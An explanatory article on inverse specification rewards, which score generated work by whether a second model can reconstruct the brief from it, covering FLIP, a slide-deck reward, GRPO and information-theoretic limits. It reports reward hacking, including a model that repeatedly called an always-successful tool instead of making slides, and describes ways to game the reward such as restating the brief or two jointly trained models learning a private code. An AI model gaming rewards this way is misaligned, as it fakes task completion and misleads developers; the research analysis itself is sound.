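# Inverse specification rewards: scoring generated work by whether a language model can recover the brief from it

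## What an inverse specification reward is

An inverse specification reward is a way of scoring a language model's work when no simple check can show whether the work is good. A second language model, which has not seen the original request, receives the finished work and tries to reconstruct the request. The closer the reconstruction is to the real request, the higher the score. Developers can use the score to pick the best of several drafts or to train the first model to produce higher-scoring work.

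Suppose a finance manager asks a model for a slide deck. The request, or *brief*, gives a topic (cutting the company's cloud computing costs), an audience (the board of directors), a length (eight slides) and a few themes, such as idle servers and long-term supplier discounts. When the brief is a single prompt, researchers usually call it the instruction. The model that writes the deck is the *generator*, and the deck is the *artefact*. A program then gives the deck, without the brief, to another model, the *reconstructor*, and asks it for the topic, audience, length and themes. If the reconstructor returns "cutting cloud spending, for senior executives, eight slides", it has recovered most of the brief. A *comparison function* compares this answer with the original brief and returns the reward, perhaps 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The function may simply count shared words, or it may be another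 model that rates how similar the two briefs are.

If the generator had written eight slides explaining what cloud computing is, the reconstructor would more likely have produced a brief for an introductory talk for new staff. The score would then have dropped, without any model being asked whether the deck was good.

Two papers from early 2026 developed the method. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) applied it to general instructions under the name FLIP (FLipped Inference for Prompt reconstruction) and compared it with direct grading by the same small models. A month later, *Learning to Present* (Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam, 2026) coined the term "inverse specification reward" for one of six components in the reward for a model that researches and builds business slide decks.

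The reward is called "inverse" because the generator goes from brief to artefact and the reconstructor goes from artefact back to brief. It is easy to confuse with two other methods that have "inverse" in their names. Inverse reinforcement learning, as *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it, aims to learn a reward function from an expert's demonstrated behaviour. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) tried to infer what a designer really wanted from the reward function the designer had written. Both methods estimate an unknown objective. With an inverse specification reward, the developer already has the brief and has it reconstructed only to measure how well it can be recovered.

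### What a reward does in training

In reinforcement learning a model produces an output, some procedure gives the output a number, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour) so that outputs with high numbers become more likely. Nobody has to supply a correct output for the model to copy. The standard result behind this, the policy gradient theorem, gives the direction in which to move the weights $\theta$:

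$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\right]$$

$J$ is the average reward, $\tau$ is an output sampled from the model, $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability the model gives to that output, and $R(\tau)$ is the reward. As Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam stress, the derivative applies only to the log-probability. The reward is just a multiplier, so it can come from a procedure that has no derivative, such as a software test, a person's mark out of ten, or a chain of steps that renders some slides, queries another company's model and counts matching words. Without this property, it would be very awkward to train on a procedure as indirect as reconstruction.

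Both of the 2026 papers train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's paper on mathematical reasoning. GRPO modifies an older method, PPO, which uses a second network, typically about as large as the model being trained, to estimate the expected score. GRPO drops that network and uses the average score of several outputs for the same prompt instead. Suppose the generator writes four decks for the cloud-cost brief that score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives *advantages* of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a deck receives that deck's advantage. Training makes the first two decks more likely and the last two less likely, with the strongest push on the first and last.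 A cap limits how much any single update can gain from moving the model away from its previous version.

Only differences within the group count. Add 0.1 to all four scores and the advantages stay the same, so a reward can be much too generous overall and still train well, provided that it sorts the outputs for each brief sensibly. What it cannot do is give every deck the same score. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes throwing such groups away because they provide no gradient. The size of the group matters too. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question and Wang and colleagues used eight, but Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam used two. With two outputs the advantages always come out at +1 and −1 unless the scores tie, so a deck that wins by a hair gets the same push as one that is far better. (Some later versions of GRPO,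 including the one in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), subtract the mean but skip the division, which keeps the size of the gap.)

Training of this kind raises whatever number the developer has chosen, which never quite matches what the developer wants. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without doing the task better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that designers make sure a reward works in the training scenarios they think of, and the problem arises when the system meets a scenario they had not considered. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam encountered a clear case. Their set-up gave a reward bonus of 0.01 for any successful action, and one tool, which reviewed the current state of the deck, always reported success. After 1,000 training steps, the model called that tool on all 35 of its turns and made no slides. The loophole was in the bonus, not the reconstruction score, but training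 on a reconstruction score also favors any way of raising it without doing the task better.

### Work without an answer key

A few lines of code can check whether an output is right when the task is a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program with a set of tests. A board presentation has no answer key, and very different decks could serve the same brief equally well. One deck may be accurate but pitched at engineers, while another suits the directors but leaves out the discounts. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes success on such open-ended tasks as ambiguous and multidimensional, with many valid ways to satisfy a request and many ways to satisfy only part of it.

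A good deck may share very little wording with a model deck written by an expert, so the resemblance between them is an unreliable measure of quality. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made this case for chatbot answers in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They considered it extremely hard to devise a rule-based program for grading answers to open questions. They also considered it ineffective to use the older metrics BLEU and ROUGE, which measure the similarity between an output and a reference answer. Human graders do well enough, but they are slow and expensive.

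Instead, they asked a strong large language model (LLM) to do the grading, a practice they called *LLM-as-a-judge*. In the three forms they described, the judge picks the better of two answers to a question, scores a single answer, or grades with a reference solution where one exists. They compared the judges' verdicts with about 3,000 votes by experts and another 3,000 by members of the public on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put the same question to two anonymous chatbots and choose between the replies. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with the human preference more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. They also documented biases in the judges, including one toward long answers. Still, LLM-as-a-judge became the usual substitute for a checkable answer because it matched human judgment this well and cost much less.

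It later spread from evaluation to training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks, and a model that grades responses to general requests against written criteria. *Olmo 3* describes reinforcement learning on roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and chat, using a mix of automatic checks and model judges.

The criteria in such systems are usually set out in a *rubric*, an explicit list of things a good answer should do. In the set-up that *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) formalises, the judge receives the request, the response and one criterion at a time, and returns true or false. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. The judge has a narrower question to answer, but somebody has to write the rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field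 by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), cites the medical benchmark HealthBench, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations. Models can draft rubrics far more cheaply, but the survey also cites evidence that poor rubrics mislead the grader. Wang and colleagues give the expense of writing rubrics as a reason for wanting a reward that needs neither a rubric nor a reference answer.

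### A verdict or a reconstruction

A judge sees both the brief and the artefact and gives a verdict. A reconstructor sees only the artefact and never gives one. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, with $x$ for the instruction, $y$ for the response, $r$ for the reward and $\phi$ for the weights of the grading model, a judge samples the reward directly:

$$r \sim p_\phi(r \mid x, y)$$

FLIP takes two steps:

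$$x' \sim p_\phi(x' \mid y), \qquad r = s(x, x')$$

The model first infers an instruction $x'$ from the response alone, and the comparison function $s$ then measures how similar $x'$ is to the real instruction. The real instruction has to be hidden from the model during the first step, because otherwise the model could copy it.

A judge of the cloud-cost deck has to weigh relevance, clarity, tone and accuracy and combine them into a single score, say 7 out of 10, while a reconstructor only has to write a short piece of ordinary text. Wang and colleagues suspect that this difference matters most for small models, which they define as those with at most 8 billion parameters. They cite research from 2023 in which even GPT-4 consistently validated its own answers only 76% of the time, and smaller models did worse. If models generate text more reliably than they assess it, a method that only requires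 generating text relies on the task they do better. Wang and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about why FLIP works.

Reconstruction also means comparing briefs instead of decks. The objection to reference answers was that a good deck can look nothing like the expert's. But every deck in the example answers the same brief, which the developer has on file, so a reconstructed brief can be checked against it even though open-ended work may have no single correct output. Word overlap is a poor measure of whether two decks are equally good, but a better one of whether two one-line descriptions name the same task. If a model rates the similarity instead, the reward again relies on a model as a kind of judge, but that model compares only two short texts and never sees the deck.

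However, a reconstructor can detect a fault only if the fault changes its guess. Suppose the deck overstates the company's cloud bill tenfold. A judge might catch the error, particularly if it has the accounts, but the reconstructor can still return "cloud costs, board of directors, eight slides" and earn the deck full marks. The reconstructor tends to do better than a judge when a deck wanders off its subject. Off-topic answers that read well can easily mislead judges, according to research that Wang and colleagues cite, whereas a reconstructor that sees only the text will tend to infer the request that the text answers.

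### One score for the whole artefact

Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam call their inverse specification reward a "holistic quality signal". "Holistic" has a fairly exact meaning in grading, which Chen and colleagues borrow from educational assessment. A holistic scheme gives one overall judgement, an analytic scheme scores several dimensions of quality separately, and an atomic scheme uses yes-or-no questions. Most of the slide-making reward is analytic, with separate components for such things as whether each slide has a title, whether the slides render properly and whether they look professional. The inverse specification component gives the whole deck a single score.

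The score combines separate matches on four parts of the brief (topic, audience, number of slides and themes), but it doesn't mark individual slides. To identify the audience, for example, the reconstructor may have to combine evidence from the title slide, the level of detail in a chart and the recommendations at the end. Eight tidy slides with no coherent overall message could pass every slide-by-slide check and still leave the reconstructor with little evidence of the brief. The two authors want the component to catch this kind of failure. However, a low score doesn't show the developer which slide to fix. The score is "holistic" in that it applies to the entire deck, but it covers only as much of the deck's quality as affects the reconstructor's guess about the brief.

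## How the reward is computed

The reconstructor replies in a fixed format so that a program can extract its answer and compare it with the real brief. In the two 2026 papers, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam have the reconstructor fill in a form with four fields, while Wang and colleagues have it write a single instruction in ordinary prose.

### Filling in a form

The prompt for the slide reward is very short. It tells the reconstructor to look at the deck and predict a topic, an audience, a number of slides and a list of key themes. The reply comes in JSON, a text format that labels each value, so the program can find the audience without having to interpret a sentence. Each field gets a sub-score $s$, and the program combines the four:

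$$r_{\text{recon}} = 0.40\,s_{\text{topic}} + 0.25\,s_{\text{audience}} + 0.15\,s_{\text{count}} + 0.20\,s_{\text{themes}}$$

The topic sub-score is the word overlap between the predicted topic and the real one. The audience sub-score gives credit for an exact match, a partial match or some shared words. The slide-count sub-score is the ratio of the predicted number to the real one, so a guess of six for an eight-slide brief gets 0.75. The themes sub-score is the overlap between the predicted themes and the words of the topic.

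The cloud-cost deck might fare like this, with invented sub-scores:

| Field | Real brief | Reconstruction | Sub-score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | cutting cloud computing costs | reducing cloud costs | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Audience | board of directors | company board | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Slide count | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Themes | idle servers; long-term supplier discounts | idle servers; supplier discounts; cloud spending | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

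The total of 0.55 looks harsh, since the reconstructor got almost everything right. It lost points on the topic for writing "reducing" instead of "cutting" and for leaving out "computing". The theme score is odder, because the reconstructor got no credit for naming idle servers and supplier discounts, both of which the finance manager asked for. Neither phrase contains a word from the topic. The 0.25 for themes comes entirely from the word "cloud" in the vague third theme. If the reconstructor had listed "cloud costs" and "cloud computing" instead, it would have matched three of the topic's four words and scored 0.75 on themes.

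In effect, 60% of the score depends on the topic. A deck can omit every theme the client cares about without losing points in the themes field, as long as the themes it does have repeat the topic's vocabulary. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam may have had nothing but the topic to compare the themes with. They describe briefs that vary in length, audience, type of content and "confidence" level, but they don't mention a list of themes. A developer whose briefs do list themes could compare the guessed themes with that list instead.

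The slide count is the easiest field to recover. The reconstructor only has to count the slides, so an eight-slide deck for an eight-slide brief will normally get the full 0.15 whatever the slides contain. A deck of the wrong length loses points, but a line of code could check the length without a language model, and another component of the slide reward already does. Only the audience field, a quarter of the score, depends much on tone and level of detail, though the title slide may name the audience.

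### Writing out an instruction

FLIP prompts the model, without a form, to act as an "instruction reconstructor" and infer the one instruction that would most plausibly have produced the response. The model should state the user's intent, the required format and any constraints, and add nothing that the response doesn't support. It should also avoid following the response's phrasing or examples too closely, because a list of twenty animated films might otherwise lead to an instruction that names all twenty. The model briefly explains its reasoning and then gives the instruction, again in JSON.

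Small models often fail at this step. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark tests, FLIP produced a usable result 76.6% of the time on average, ranging from 62.3% for the OLMo 2 models to 95.6% for Mistral. A judge that gave marks out of ten did about as well, at 78.6%. The researchers count every unusable result as an error, because a reply that can't be parsed provides no reward for training.

Many chat requests include a *system prompt*, in which a developer gives standing instructions such as "answer in formal English", along with the user's message. For these requests, FLIP shows the reconstructor the user's message, asks it to recover only the system prompt, and compares the result with the real one. In longer conversations the reconstructor also sees the earlier turns, because a response like "Yes, but the second one is cheaper" can't be traced to a request without them. FLIP doesn't test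 whether the response lets the reconstructor recover anything it has already seen, so when there is a system prompt, an answer that keeps to the developer's formal English but botches the user's question may lose very little reward.

In principle, a response could have come from many different instructions, and the reward should take all of them into account. With $x$ for the real instruction, $x'$ for a reconstructed one, $y$ for the response and $s$ for the comparison function, as before, the reward would be an average:

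$$r = \sum_{x'} p_\phi(x' \mid y)\, s(x, x')$$

Computing the reward exactly would mean comparing every possible instruction with the real one and weighting each result by how likely that instruction is, given the response. That would take far too much computation, so FLIP uses a single guess. Wang and colleagues justify this by assuming that a detailed response makes one instruction, or a cluster of near-identical ones, much more likely than the rest, and that small changes to the guess barely affect the comparison. The second assumption is questionable for the comparison function they chose, which counts words.

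That function is word-level F1, an old measure from information retrieval. The program puts both instructions in lower case, strips out punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and counts the words they share. *Precision* is the share of the reconstruction's words that appear in the original, and *recall* is the share of the original's words that appear in the reconstruction. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low:

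$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the original instruction is "Write a short memo on cutting cloud costs" and the reconstruction is "Write a memo explaining how to reduce cloud costs". Without articles, they have seven and eight words and share four: "write", "memo", "cloud" and "costs". Precision is 4/8, or 0.50, recall is 4/7, or 0.57, and F1 is 0.53. Now suppose the response was about layoffs, and the reconstructor returns "Write a short memo on cutting cloud staff". This reconstruction gets the subject of the original instruction wrong, but its F1 is higher, at 0.86, because six of its seven words match.

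The errors are usually less dramatic, but real scores can be very close. One prompt in the benchmark asks for reasons for and against the use of the atomic bomb in 1945. A response that gave both sides scored 0.341, and another that described how American public opinion changed after the bombings scored 0.318. The scores were close even though the reconstructor wrote an instruction about arguments from the first response and one about public opinion from the second. The instruction about public opinion shared "1945" and "reasons" with the original prompt, while the other said "bombs" where the prompt said "bomb". A good answer can score well below 0.5, as the first response did, but FLIP still ranked the two correctly, which is all that choosing between them requires.

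Computing the reward takes one call to a language model, as with an ordinary judge, but the input is shorter because it leaves out the instruction. Wang and colleagues' published code adds FLIP to an existing GRPO training program as another type of judge. A developer can switch between FLIP and a conventional judge by changing a label in the training data.

### Why counting words worked best

A language model writes the reconstruction, which is then graded by counting words. Wang and colleagues tried eight other comparison functions on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model scores the best of four responses to each prompt highest. Random choice gets 25%. Four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, wrote the reconstructions. Several of the alternatives use *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a word or text.

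| Comparison function | What it compares | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level F1 | shared words | 37.4% |
| BERTScore | embeddings of individual words | 36.1% |
| BLEU and ROUGE-L combined | shared phrases and word order | 35.3% |
| ROUGE-L | longest sequence of shared words | 35.2% |
| BLEU | shared runs of words | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-32B as rater | a larger model's score from 0 to 1 | 31.8% |
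| RoBERTa embeddings | one embedding per instruction | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-8B as rater | a model's score from 0 to 1 | 27.3% |
| The reconstructor as rater | its own score from 0 to 1 | 21.0% |

F1 beat BERTScore only narrowly, and BERTScore did slightly better when the 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote the reconstructions. Counting words with F1 beat asking a model for a rating by a much wider margin. When the reconstructor rated its own reconstruction, it did worse than chance. Part of the reason may be that the benchmark counts ties as errors, and a model that gives scores such as 0.8 will produce many ties. Wang and colleagues see the result as further evidence that language models are poor at fine-grained judgement. That fits their explanation for why FLIP works, but the largest rater they tried had 32 billion parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence about the much stronger models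 of late 2026. Using a model as a rater can also introduce the biases of LLM judges.

They also read through examples and suggested why F1 might beat BERTScore. A poor response often answers a question close to the real one, so the reconstruction is close in meaning but still wrong. Their example pairs "List three causes of the French Revolution" with a request for an overview of the Revolution that focuses on its causes. The embeddings of the two may be nearly the same, while F1 deducts points for every word that differs. Similarly, "New York City" and "Los Angeles" have similar embeddings, but a guide to one is useless to someone who asked about the other. They also suspect that embeddings add more noise than information because instructions are short. F1's strictness is a drawback when the reconstructor has merely picked a synonym, as in the cloud memo. F1 also fails when the instruction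 and response are in different languages, and for that case they recommend using a language model as the rater instead.

The comparison function seems to matter more than the wording of the reconstructor's prompt. With three small Llama 3 models, three versions of the prompt gave accuracies of 31.0%, 32.2% and 31.5%.

A simpler reward would skip the reconstruction and count the words that the instruction shares with the response itself. Wang and colleagues compared this direct overlap with FLIP by having a model write 16 answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, a single answer was right 54.0% of the time. Choosing with FLIP raised this to 62.5%, while choosing by direct overlap lowered it to 52.3%. On competition mathematics, the figures were 23.7% for a single answer, 27.1% with FLIP and 22.3% with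 direct overlap. The reconstruction step evidently provides most of the useful information. Direct overlap would also be easy to exploit in training, because a response that merely repeats the instruction gets a perfect score.

Other designs compute the score without a written reconstruction. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) trains a small decoder to predict the prompt's embedding from a representation of the response, and uses the prediction error as the score, so lower is better. Another option is to measure the probability a language model assigns to the original brief after reading the artefact. Both avoid penalising synonyms directly, but an embedding or a probability doesn't show a developer what task the reconstructor inferred.

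### Missed and invented requirements

A reconstructed brief can leave out something the real one asked for, which suggests that the artefact left it out too. It can also contain a requirement that the real brief never mentioned, perhaps because the generator added material. For future work, Wang and colleagues propose that a second model could compare the two briefs and give the generator feedback on what it missed, added or misinterpreted. F1 treats omissions and additions alike, since missed words lower recall and invented words lower precision. A developer may not want that, because the board would probably mind missing supplier discounts more than an unrequested slide on security.

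Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, penalise the two errors separately. PRISM is a tool for monitoring AI agents. It doesn't read what a model writes. It reads the model's *activations*, the internal numerical states that the model computes as it writes, and lists the instructions they seem to contain, including any that an attacker has hidden in a web page or an email. The training reward for the tool is:

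$$r = 1.0 \times \text{coverage} - 0.4 \times \text{hallucination} - \text{length penalty}$$

Coverage is the share of the real instructions that PRISM's list recovers, and hallucination is the share of items on the list that are false. A separate language model decides which items match. The length penalty applies if the list has more than 1.5 times as many items as the real one, or fewer than half as many. It subtracts 0.15 for each item outside that range. Without this penalty, PRISM could pad its list with paraphrases or combine several instructions into one item to reduce the risk of hallucination.

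If a brief has five requirements and a reconstruction lists four items, three correct and one invented, coverage is 3/5 and hallucination is 1/4, so the reward is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Deleting the invented item would raise the reward to 0.6, and replacing it with a fourth correct one would raise it to 0.8. Gressel and colleagues give coverage more weight than hallucination because nobody notices when a monitor misses a hidden instruction, whereas a person who checks the list can spot a false item. Someone grading slide decks would have different reasons and might well choose different weights.

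Catching additions that the brief didn't ask for would require a stricter definition of hallucination than PRISM's, which counts an item as false only if nothing in the prompt, the context or the response supports it. Under that definition, an unrequested slide on security would go unpunished because the deck itself supports the item. To catch it, the program has to compare the reconstruction with the brief alone.

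An inverse specification reward could not read activations as PRISM does. When Gressel and colleagues blocked the response's activations from drawing on the prompt, coverage fell from 0.767 to 0.538, so some of what PRISM recovers comes from the prompt and may not appear in the response. Using the prompt this way makes PRISM a better monitor, but a reward that did the same would credit a deck with requirements that no reader could find in it.

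As a comparison, GPT-5.5 also had to recover the instructions from the text of each response alone, which is almost exactly a reconstructor's job. It recovered 92% of the instructions behind ordinary single-task requests, but only 44% when the prompt combined rules about role, style, format and topic. Many rules leave few traces in the text even when the generator follows them. For example, a deck that leaves out redundancies because the brief said to looks the same as one whose author never thought of them. The test also shows how strongly the length penalty can affect the reward. GPT-5.5 invented no instructions on the ordinary requests but still received a reward of only 0.396, which implies that its lists averaged about three and a half items over the limit.

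### How much a guess would score

The reconstructor can get some of the brief right without the artefact. The 48 briefs in Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam's tests all ask for business presentations of 6 to 10 slides, for boards, venture capitalists, executives or engineers. A model given only this information could answer "eight slides, for executives" every time. If the five lengths were equally common, and the program scored the slide count by dividing the smaller number by the larger, answering eight would score 0.86 on average, which is worth 0.13 of the 0.15 points available. If the four audiences were also equally common, "executives" would be exactly right a quarter of the time and add an average of 0.06, for a total of about 0.19 before any credit for the topic.

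The *no-artefact baseline* is the score a reconstructor gets when it is given an empty deck. A deck that scores 0.55 against a baseline of 0.19 has contributed 0.36, but against a baseline of 0.50 it would have contributed only 0.05. Measuring the baseline takes little work, because the developer only has to run the reconstructor with its usual prompt and an empty deck, then score the answers as normal. Neither of the 2026 papers reports this baseline.

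Research on activations shows that a score can mislead without a control of this kind. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined methods in which one model reads another's activations and describes them in words. The standard tests used questions about simple facts, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the input. A method called LIT answered 64% of the questions correctly from the activations of a Llama 3.1 model. The same Llama model, given only the input text and the question, also got 64%. With Ministral, another small model, LIT got 61%, while the version given only the text and the question got 68%. A good score on these tests was therefore no evidence that LIT had learned anything from the activations beyond what was already in the input.

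A related check is to give the reconstructor the wrong artefact. *The Code of Theseus* (2026), which studied whether language models can recover design documents from software, made a similar comparison. The models wrote statements of a project's purpose and lists of its requirements separately, and the requirements matched 63–72% of the items in the statement of purpose. Requirements from a different project matched only 5%, so phrases that would suit any software can't explain the match. For the slide reward, a developer could show the reconstructor a deck about cybersecurity and compare its answer with the cloud-cost brief. The match would probably be well above 5%, because two business decks can easily have the same length and audience.

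A developer can also subtract the baseline from the reward. *RLPR* (2025) does this in a method that rewards a model's reasoning according to how probable it makes a known correct answer. The method calculates the probability $r$ of that answer with the reasoning and the probability $r'$ without it, and rewards the difference:

$$\hat{r} = \text{clip}(0, 1, r - r')$$

The clip keeps the result between 0 and 1, so reasoning that makes the correct answer less probable gets zero. The paper reports that the subtraction made training more stable. In an inverse specification reward, $r$ would be the score with the deck and $r'$ the score without it.

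Subtracting the baseline matters less under GRPO, however, because all the decks in a group answer the same brief and so share a baseline, and GRPO uses only the differences between their scores. The exception is when clipping turns several different scores into zeros. Guessing the brief without reading the responses can't explain FLIP's results on RewardBench 2 either, because such a guess wouldn't help identify the best of the four responses. The baseline matters most for average scores and for comparisons between briefs, since some briefs are much easier to guess than others.

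Guessable fields can still weaken training. Every deck earns nearly the same points for them, which leaves fewer points to separate a good deck from a bad one. The reconstructor also doesn't always give the same answer for the same deck. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam put the random variation at about 0.10 for the parts of their reward that rely on a language model. If two decks differ by 0.03 on the reconstruction score, chance could easily reverse their order.

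## Does a recoverable brief mean good work?

Neither a baseline nor a better comparison function can settle whether a high reconstruction score means a good deck. That depends on an argument which both of the 2026 papers give only briefly. Wang and colleagues start from the intuition that a reader should be able to infer the request behind a response if the response is good and has enough length and detail. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam add that a confused or off-topic presentation won't allow an accurate reconstruction. Written out, the argument has three premises:

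1. Good work expresses its brief.
2. A competent reader can infer from the work what it expresses.
3. Bad work loses or distorts its brief.

If all three claims are true, recovery tracks quality. The first two imply only that good work gets a high score. Bad work could get one too, just as many sick people have a normal temperature. A reward has to separate good work from bad, so this one depends mostly on the third claim, that a model can't recover the brief from bad work. That claim is true of only some kinds of bad work.

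### Why generic work scores badly

The claim is most convincing for generic work, such as a deck of platitudes about saving money. Bayes' theorem explains why:

$$\log p(\text{brief} \mid \text{artefact}) = \log p(\text{artefact} \mid \text{brief}) + \log p(\text{brief}) - \log p(\text{artefact})$$

The left-hand side is the log of the probability that an ideal reader would give to the real brief after seeing only the artefact. On the right, the first term measures how likely the generator is to produce this artefact from this brief. The second measures how common the brief is. It is the same for every artefact that answers the brief, so it can't affect their ranking. The last term, which is subtracted, measures how likely the artefact is across all briefs. An artefact therefore scores well when it is much more likely under its own brief than under the others.

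Suppose there are 48 equally likely briefs, and the generator is equally likely to write a certain bland deck for any of 12 of them. An ideal reader of that deck gives the real brief a probability of 1/12. If only the cloud-cost brief could have led to a deck about idle servers and supplier discounts, an ideal reader of that deck gives the real brief a probability of 1. Making the generator more likely to produce the bland deck for all 12 briefs doesn't help the reader, because it raises the deck's probability under the real brief and its average probability across all briefs by the same factor. An unusual feature, such as a lime-green colour scheme, doesn't help either if it is equally rare under every brief, because it lowers both probabilities by the same factor.

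Chatbot researchers used this idea a decade earlier. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, observed that models trained to give likely replies tended to give safe ones, such as "I don't know", whatever the user had written. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, had one model write 16 replies to each message and a second model pick the reply that made the message most probable. A bland reply fits many messages, so it makes no particular message very probable. This selection raised the share of distinct two-word sequences in the replies from 26% to 46%. The selected replies matched human reference answers slightly less well on BLEU, but human judges may have preferred them to replies written by people.

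Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, made the penalty on generic answers adjustable. They trained a language model that reads text backwards, from the last word to the first, and combined its estimate of the prompt with an ordinary model's estimate of the response:

$$\text{score} = p(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})^{1-\lambda} \times p(\text{prompt} \mid \text{response})^{\lambda}$$

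Taking logs and substituting Bayes' theorem gives

$$\log \text{score} = \log p(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt}) - \lambda \log p(\text{response}) + \text{constant}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the score is just the likelihood of the response, and "I don't know" can score highest. At $\lambda = 1$ the score depends only on how well a reader can recover the prompt from the response.

These formulas have no term for what a client would want. The term $\log p(\text{artefact} \mid \text{brief})$ is high for a typical response to the brief, and a typical response may be mediocre. The formula favours work that is typical of this brief and of no other. FLIP and the slide reward take one guess at the brief and count words instead of computing the probabilities, so they penalise generic work only to the extent that it leads to a wrong or incomplete guess.

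### A code would score as well as a deck

Averaging over all the briefs turns the argument into one about *mutual information*, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. With $B$ for the brief and $A$ for the artefact,

$$I(B;A) = H(B) - H(B \mid A)$$

$H(B)$, the *entropy* of the brief, is a reader's uncertainty before seeing the artefact, in bits. $H(B \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Calculating mutual information exactly requires an ideal reader, and a real reconstructor falls short of one. Barber and Agakov showed in 2003 that an imperfect reader still provides a lower bound. *Variational Information Maximization for Feature Selection* (2016) gives it in a form equivalent to this:

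$$I(B;A) \ge H(B) + \mathbb{E}[\log q(B \mid A)]$$

Here $q(B \mid A)$ is the probability that the reconstructor gives to the real brief. If $p$ stands for the ideal reader's probabilities, the mutual information equals $H(B) + \mathbb{E}[\log p(B \mid A)]$. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) notes that replacing $p$ with $q$ lowers this total by exactly the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of $q$ from $p$, a measure of the mismatch between two distributions. This divergence is never negative, so no reader can give the real brief a higher log-probability on average than the ideal reader does. The bound would be exact if the reconstructor had the ideal reader's probabilities.

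The developer chooses the briefs, which fixes $H(B)$. Training the generator to raise the reconstructor's average log-probability therefore raises the lower bound on mutual information. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) uses the same proof to justify training on reconstruction for teams of cooperating AI agents.

However, mutual information depends only on how well a reader can tell from the artefacts which brief each one answers. Suppose the generator answered the cloud-cost brief with the number 17 and every other brief with a number of its own. A reader who knew the code would have no uncertainty left, so $H(B \mid A)$ would be zero and the mutual information would reach its maximum, $H(B)$. Any one-to-one code achieves this, whether or not the artefacts are any good. If a developer trained the reconstructor and the generator together, the two models could learn such a code. A fixed, general-purpose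 reconstructor could not recover the brief from "17", which rules out arbitrary codes, but it can read plain English, so a descriptive title can still serve as a code.

The code can also be very short. Picking one of 48 equally likely briefs takes $\log_2 48$, or about 5.6 bits, so six well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough. The 48 briefs that Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam used include "Cloud Cost Optimization", "Edge Computing Analysis" and "B2B Sales Automation". A reader with the list could identify any of these from the title slide. The other seven slides of an eight-slide deck could then be excellent or blank without changing the mutual information, so a deck can earn the maximum reward well before it is good.

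The actual reconstructor doesn't have the list, so it has more possibilities to choose from. But telling apart even 10,000 equally likely topics would take only 13.3 bits, and a title can supply that much information. Real scores stay below the ceiling, partly because word overlap penalises synonyms regardless of the deck's quality.

Richer briefs raise the ceiling. Ten independent yes-or-no requirements would add ten bits, which an ordinary title couldn't convey. But much of what makes a deck good isn't in the brief. Yin and colleagues note that responses usually vary much more than prompts, so it is easier to infer a prompt from a response than to predict a response from a prompt. They see this as an advantage because it should give a sharper signal, but it also means that the brief leaves most of the response open. Mutual information can't exceed $H(B)$, so the score can reflect at most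 5.6 bits of information about the choices that go into a deck. Two decks that both make the brief obvious may still differ in the order of the argument, the choice of charts and the accuracy of the figures, and the score wouldn't reflect any of these differences.

### Bad work that keeps its brief

The simplest bad deck with a recoverable brief is a single slide that restates the brief, such as "Cutting cloud computing costs: a presentation for the board of directors." Under the slide reward's formula, this deck can get full marks for topic and audience. It can also get full marks for themes, because the program compares them with the words of the topic. It loses points only on slide count, where one slide instead of eight earns 0.02 out of 0.15, so its total is 0.87. If the slide also listed the deck's length as eight slides, the reconstructor might repeat the number and bring the score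 to 1. Other components of the slide reward would penalise the missing slides, but the reconstruction score would not.

Training can lead a model to restate its prompt. Zhang and colleagues, who used the probability of the original message to choose among replies, also tried it as a reward for reinforcement learning. The reward rose steadily, but the model easily fell into repeating the user's message, which maximises mutual information but is useless as conversation. FLIP is partly protected because its reconstructor summarises the whole response rather than just copying a restated instruction, and Wang and colleagues found no increase in restating after training with it.

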